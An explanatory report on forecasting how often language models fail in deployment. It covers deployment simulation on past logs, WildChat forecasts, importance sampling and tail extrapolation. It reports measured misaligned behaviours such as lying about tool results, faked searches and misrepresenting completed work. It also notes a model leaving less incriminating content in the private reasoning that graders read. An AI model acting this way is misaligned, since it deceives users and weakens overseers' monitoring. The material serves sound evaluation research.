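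Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is. A researcher could ask whether Claude helped with a request it should have refused, and get a count of each answer. In 250,000 conversations, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 25 failures and a margin of 39%, as long as the count was above the minimum.

The researcher still couldn't measure Claude's grading errors on this sample, because that requires reading conversations. Before the main run, the partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. They could label some of those chats by hand to estimate the false positive rate on WildChat, but the rate may be different on Claude.ai.

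Before Anthropic published the results that the three groups received, it asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic therefore plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will also hide more of the rare failures.

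## Can logs from one model predict the failure rate of the next?

Before releasing a new model, a developer has deployment logs only from earlier models. Williams and colleagues tested whether these logs can forecast the new model's failure rates. They took real conversations with the old model and had the new model write the next response, a method called deployment simulation.

### How deployment simulation works

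The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from the old model's log, and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
2. Have the new model write the next response in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions, grade the responses, and use the share flagged in each category as the forecast.
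5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on its production traffic and compare.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a birthday poem and then for a ruder version. The simulation keeps both requests and the first poem, deletes GPT-5.2's second poem, and has GPT-5.4 write a new one. GPT-5.4 therefore continues from a poem it didn't write, and the user never reacts to its answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

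The study used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of its 20 failure categories, 11 cover disallowed content and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool results. The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

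### Direction and size of the changes

Nine of the disallowed content categories also have scores on OpenAI's hard test prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over three model updates. In 13 of these, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard-prompt scores did so in seven (54%).

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism. Every model scored 0% on those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the hard prompts in seven. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight and the hard prompts in nine, so neither was much better than a coin toss. Across all 20 categories, including those without hard prompts, the simulation was right for 84% of the larger changes.

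The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale, over 60 pairs of category and model. A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and forecasters can already see which ones in the old model's log. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation computed from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's production rates. The geometric mean error is a factor of about 1.75 for the simulation and 1.8 for the repeated rates.

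The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

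The worst error was for calculator hacking, the faked searches that began with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Sampling error can't explain this, because 35.2 per 100,000 is nearly 250 flagged turns in a sample of 700,000. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

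### The test against unchanged rates

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the forecast of unchanged rates. It scored each forecast p against the K failures observed in N turns with the loss

−[K·ln p + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)]/N,

which is smaller when the forecast makes the observed count more likely. The simulation had the smaller loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly larger. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time.

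This score gives common failures far more influence than rare ones. The simulation gained most on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise, and lost most on fabricated facts, where it predicted a fall by half but the rate rose. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, and without fabricated facts the simulation would have had the better average. Because the result depends so much on one or two of the 20 categories, the test can't show that the methods are equally good, but it also doesn't support the claim that the simulation is better.

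The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the unchanged forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The first comparison favors the simulation, because selecting categories that changed this much guarantees that the unchanged forecast is wrong by at least that factor in all 11. A developer can't select categories by how much their rates changed before the new model is released.

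The second hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than rates estimated from the hard prompts. The team made those estimates by fitting the relationship between test scores and production rates over the three earlier models. The simulation did better in six of nine categories. After seeing the results, the team found and corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates, which made them more accurate and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues therefore say the result should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts from before the release supported neither hypothesis, with p-values of 0.64 and 0.13.

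### Errors from the simulation and from changed usage

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently. To separate these errors, write r(X) for model X's production rate and r(X→Y) for its rate when it answers conversations from model Y's log. The ratio of the forecast to the observed rate is then

r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)].

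In the first bracket, GPT-5.4 answers messages from its own log, so any difference from production comes from the environment or sampling noise. In the second, only the source of the conversations changes. Suppose the production rate is 30, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 12, and replaying GPT-5.2's gives 15. The environment multiplies the rate by 0.4, and the older conversations multiply it by 1.25, which partly offsets the first error. The forecast is therefore half the true rate.

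For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a technical difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that serves users. They say they have since addressed it. But the breakdown covers only one update, and a model with major new abilities could change usage much more. Williams and colleagues also suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, since failure rates vary considerably within one deployment.

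An error in the simulated environment can affect the forecast failure rate more than the predicted direction of change. The team predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, so an error that halves both rates doesn't change that prediction, but it still makes the forecast rate too low. In GPT-5.4's disallowed content categories, eight of the 11 forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous for a release decision than forecasts that are too high.

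Comparing forecast rates with production rates can't reveal grader errors that affect both. If the grader misses half of all failures in both simulation and production, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 will match an observed rate of 10, although the true rate is 20. The graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. Forecasts for future models could therefore match the measured rates even as the graders miss more failures.

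### Later models and agents

OpenAI repeated the method for GPT-5.5, using recent conversations with GPT-5.4. The simulation showed more overconfident answers and more claims to be human, but fewer invented tool results. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi writes that OpenAI thinks the grader may raise false alarms at different rates for different models, and argues that readers should assume the worst case until OpenAI has investigated this. The system card for GPT-5.6 includes OpenAI's forecasts of changes in disallowed content.

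Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of tool calls. This model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. They tested the method on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees.

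A GPT-5.4-based judge tested realism by trying to pick the real run from a pair containing a real and a simulated version of the same run. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when the model had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's own runs also gave failure rates similar to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the forecasts could work for agents.

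OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a relative change without a base rate, and the tasks came from OpenAI's employees, whose work may differ from that of its customers.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, but they can use WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final response. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production conversations. At that error, a WildChat forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a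 true rate of about 4 or 24. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation with production was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to production, although people wrote those conversations before the behaviour existed.

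In the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat has few agent-related conversations. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Outside researchers can therefore use WildChat to roughly estimate how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but not how often a coding agent lies about its tests.

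Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For 11 of the models, the order closely matched that of Petri, an automated safety test from Anthropic. This agreement doesn't validate failure rates for models from companies other than OpenAI, because OpenAI doesn't have those models' production logs for comparison.

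### Two kinds of rare failure

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate such a rate from much smaller samples, but the right method depends on why the failure is rare.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a failure the next. Let Q(c) be the probability that a model fails when it receives prompt c. The failure rate in deployment is the average of Q(c) over all prompts users send.

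Suppose model A fails with probability one in a million on every prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others. Both have a failure rate of one per million. Giving A a single prompt several million times would reveal its failure rate. Doing the same with B would almost certainly produce no failures, because finding them requires millions of different prompts. The difference also matters for safety, since anyone who finds one of B's bad prompts can make it fail every time.

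### Importance sampling over responses

Importance sampling estimates Q(c) for a single prompt when failures are rare among repeated responses. The analyst draws responses from a second model, the proposal model, which fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let t(x) be the probability that the model under test gives response x to the prompt, let g(x) be the same probability for the proposal model, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

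Q = Σ t(x)·h(x) = Σ g(x)·[t(x)/g(x)]·h(x).

The second sum is an average over the proposal model's responses. With k responses x₁ to x_k from that model, the estimate is

Q̂ = (1/k)·Σ [t(x_i)/g(x_i)]·h(x_i).

The ratio t/g corrects for sampling from the proposal model, just as the weights correct for oversampling transcripts. Suppose the tested model fails with probability 1 in 10,000 and the proposal model with probability 1 in 5. Among 500 responses from the proposal model, about 100 are failures. If every failure is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal model, each gets a weight of 0.0005, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is 9%. Sampling the tested model directly would take 1.25 million responses to reach the same relative standard error, and 500 responses would usually contain no failures.

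Real savings are smaller because the weights vary. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small differences multiply. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the tested model, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* selects a proposal model that keeps this variation low. In tests on five openly available models, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

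The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. The paper compared its estimates with 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which contain only one failure on average if the probability is 1 in 10,000. About 37% of such prompts would show no failures, and the comparison excluded prompts with none. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low to check by direct sampling.

The proposal model must also be able to produce every failure that the tested model can. Mixing some of the tested model's own token probabilities into the proposal guarantees this, but some failures may still be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the tested model fails in one way with probability 1 in a million and in another with probability 99 in a million. If the proposal model produces the first kind 20% of the time and the second only once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 500 will almost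 always contain only the first kind. The estimate will then be about 1 in a million, a hundredth of the true value, and the sample will contain no sign of the error. The estimator is unbiased only because the second kind occasionally appears and is given a very large weight.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study failures that few prompts trigger. They estimate Q(c) for each prompt in a small test set and use the highest values to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. Let L(n) be the level that Q(c) exceeds for one prompt in n. With 1,000 test prompts, an analyst can estimate L(100) directly and L(1,000) roughly, but must extrapolate to estimate L(100,000).

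The method converts each probability into a score, s = −ln(−ln Q), and assumes that for high scores

ln P(score > s) = a·s + b.

Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, shows that many distributions have tails of this form. The analyst fits a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting the probability to 1/n and solving for s gives

s = −(ln n + b)/a,

although the paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed. Because a is negative, −ln L(n) shrinks as a power of n.

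Suppose the fitted line gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent halves when n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. If the fit had instead given 10⁻⁵ for the worst in 1,000, the last forecast would be about 0.011, about one-ninth as high. A small error in the test set can therefore cause a large error in the forecast.

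In tests that used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error over all settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

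Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful text as a stand-in for Q(c), because calculating it doesn't require repeated sampling. A model can express the same harmful content in many other ways, so the true Q(c) is higher. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but that test covered one model and used prompts with much higher failure probabilities.

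The extrapolation assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the ten highest scores show the shape of the tail. If one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a special type that always causes a failure, a test set of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the fitted line can't predict those failures. Attackers also change their prompts in response to the model, so the distribution can shift. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage, which a deployment log makes possible, but they didn't test whether the extrapolation holds when the distribution changes.

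*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* combines both approaches. It estimates Q(c) by importance sampling for a test set of prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with Q(c) at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has Q(c) above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of prompts are above τ, the chance for 100 new prompts is 63%. The forecasts were accurate on new prompts, but the test was fairly easy. The paper used 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions and randomly split the resulting 7,725 prompts into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). Most questions therefore had rewordings in both sets, and the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set.

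### Newer methods from 2026

Pernice and Aranguri also estimate failures that are rare among repeated responses, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend the tested model with a variant that fails more often, using a number α that runs from 0 for the variant to 1 for the tested model. They measure the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common enough to count, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the estimate for the tested model is 0.1%.

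On one small model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling to tell prompts with at least one failure in 100,000 responses from prompts with none. A method can sort prompts well even if all its estimated rates are ten times too high, so this result doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. Importance sampling is unbiased if the proposal model can produce every failure. This method instead relies on a straight-line pattern that Pernice and Aranguri observed but can't guarantee for other models.

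*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts cause rare failures by splitting a small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose 10% of prompts produce responses longer than 1,000 words, 10% of those prompts produce more than 2,000, and 10% of those produce more than 4,000. The probability of exceeding 4,000 words is then 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method starts with the prompts that passed the last threshold and makes small random changes to them to find others that pass it. It needs only the model's responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

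The method needs a severity score with many levels, such as response length, because a yes-or-no grade provides no intermediate thresholds. The method also needs a mathematical distribution from which a program can generate new prompts. Eshra and colleagues use artificial prompts for this and say that their probabilities do not estimate prevalence in deployment.

A developer with a log can use real prompts instead. Suppose one logged prompt in 1,000 looks risky, and the new model fails on these with an average probability of 1 in 10,000. The risky prompts then contribute 1 failure per 10 million logged prompts. Estimating that rate directly to within 20% would take about 960 million responses. Importance sampling with 500 responses for each of 1,000 risky prompts would take 500,000, but a few prompts may dominate the average because Q(c) can vary so much between them. The estimate also leaves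 out the other 99.9% of prompts. If the model fails on those with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the true failure rate is about twice the estimate.
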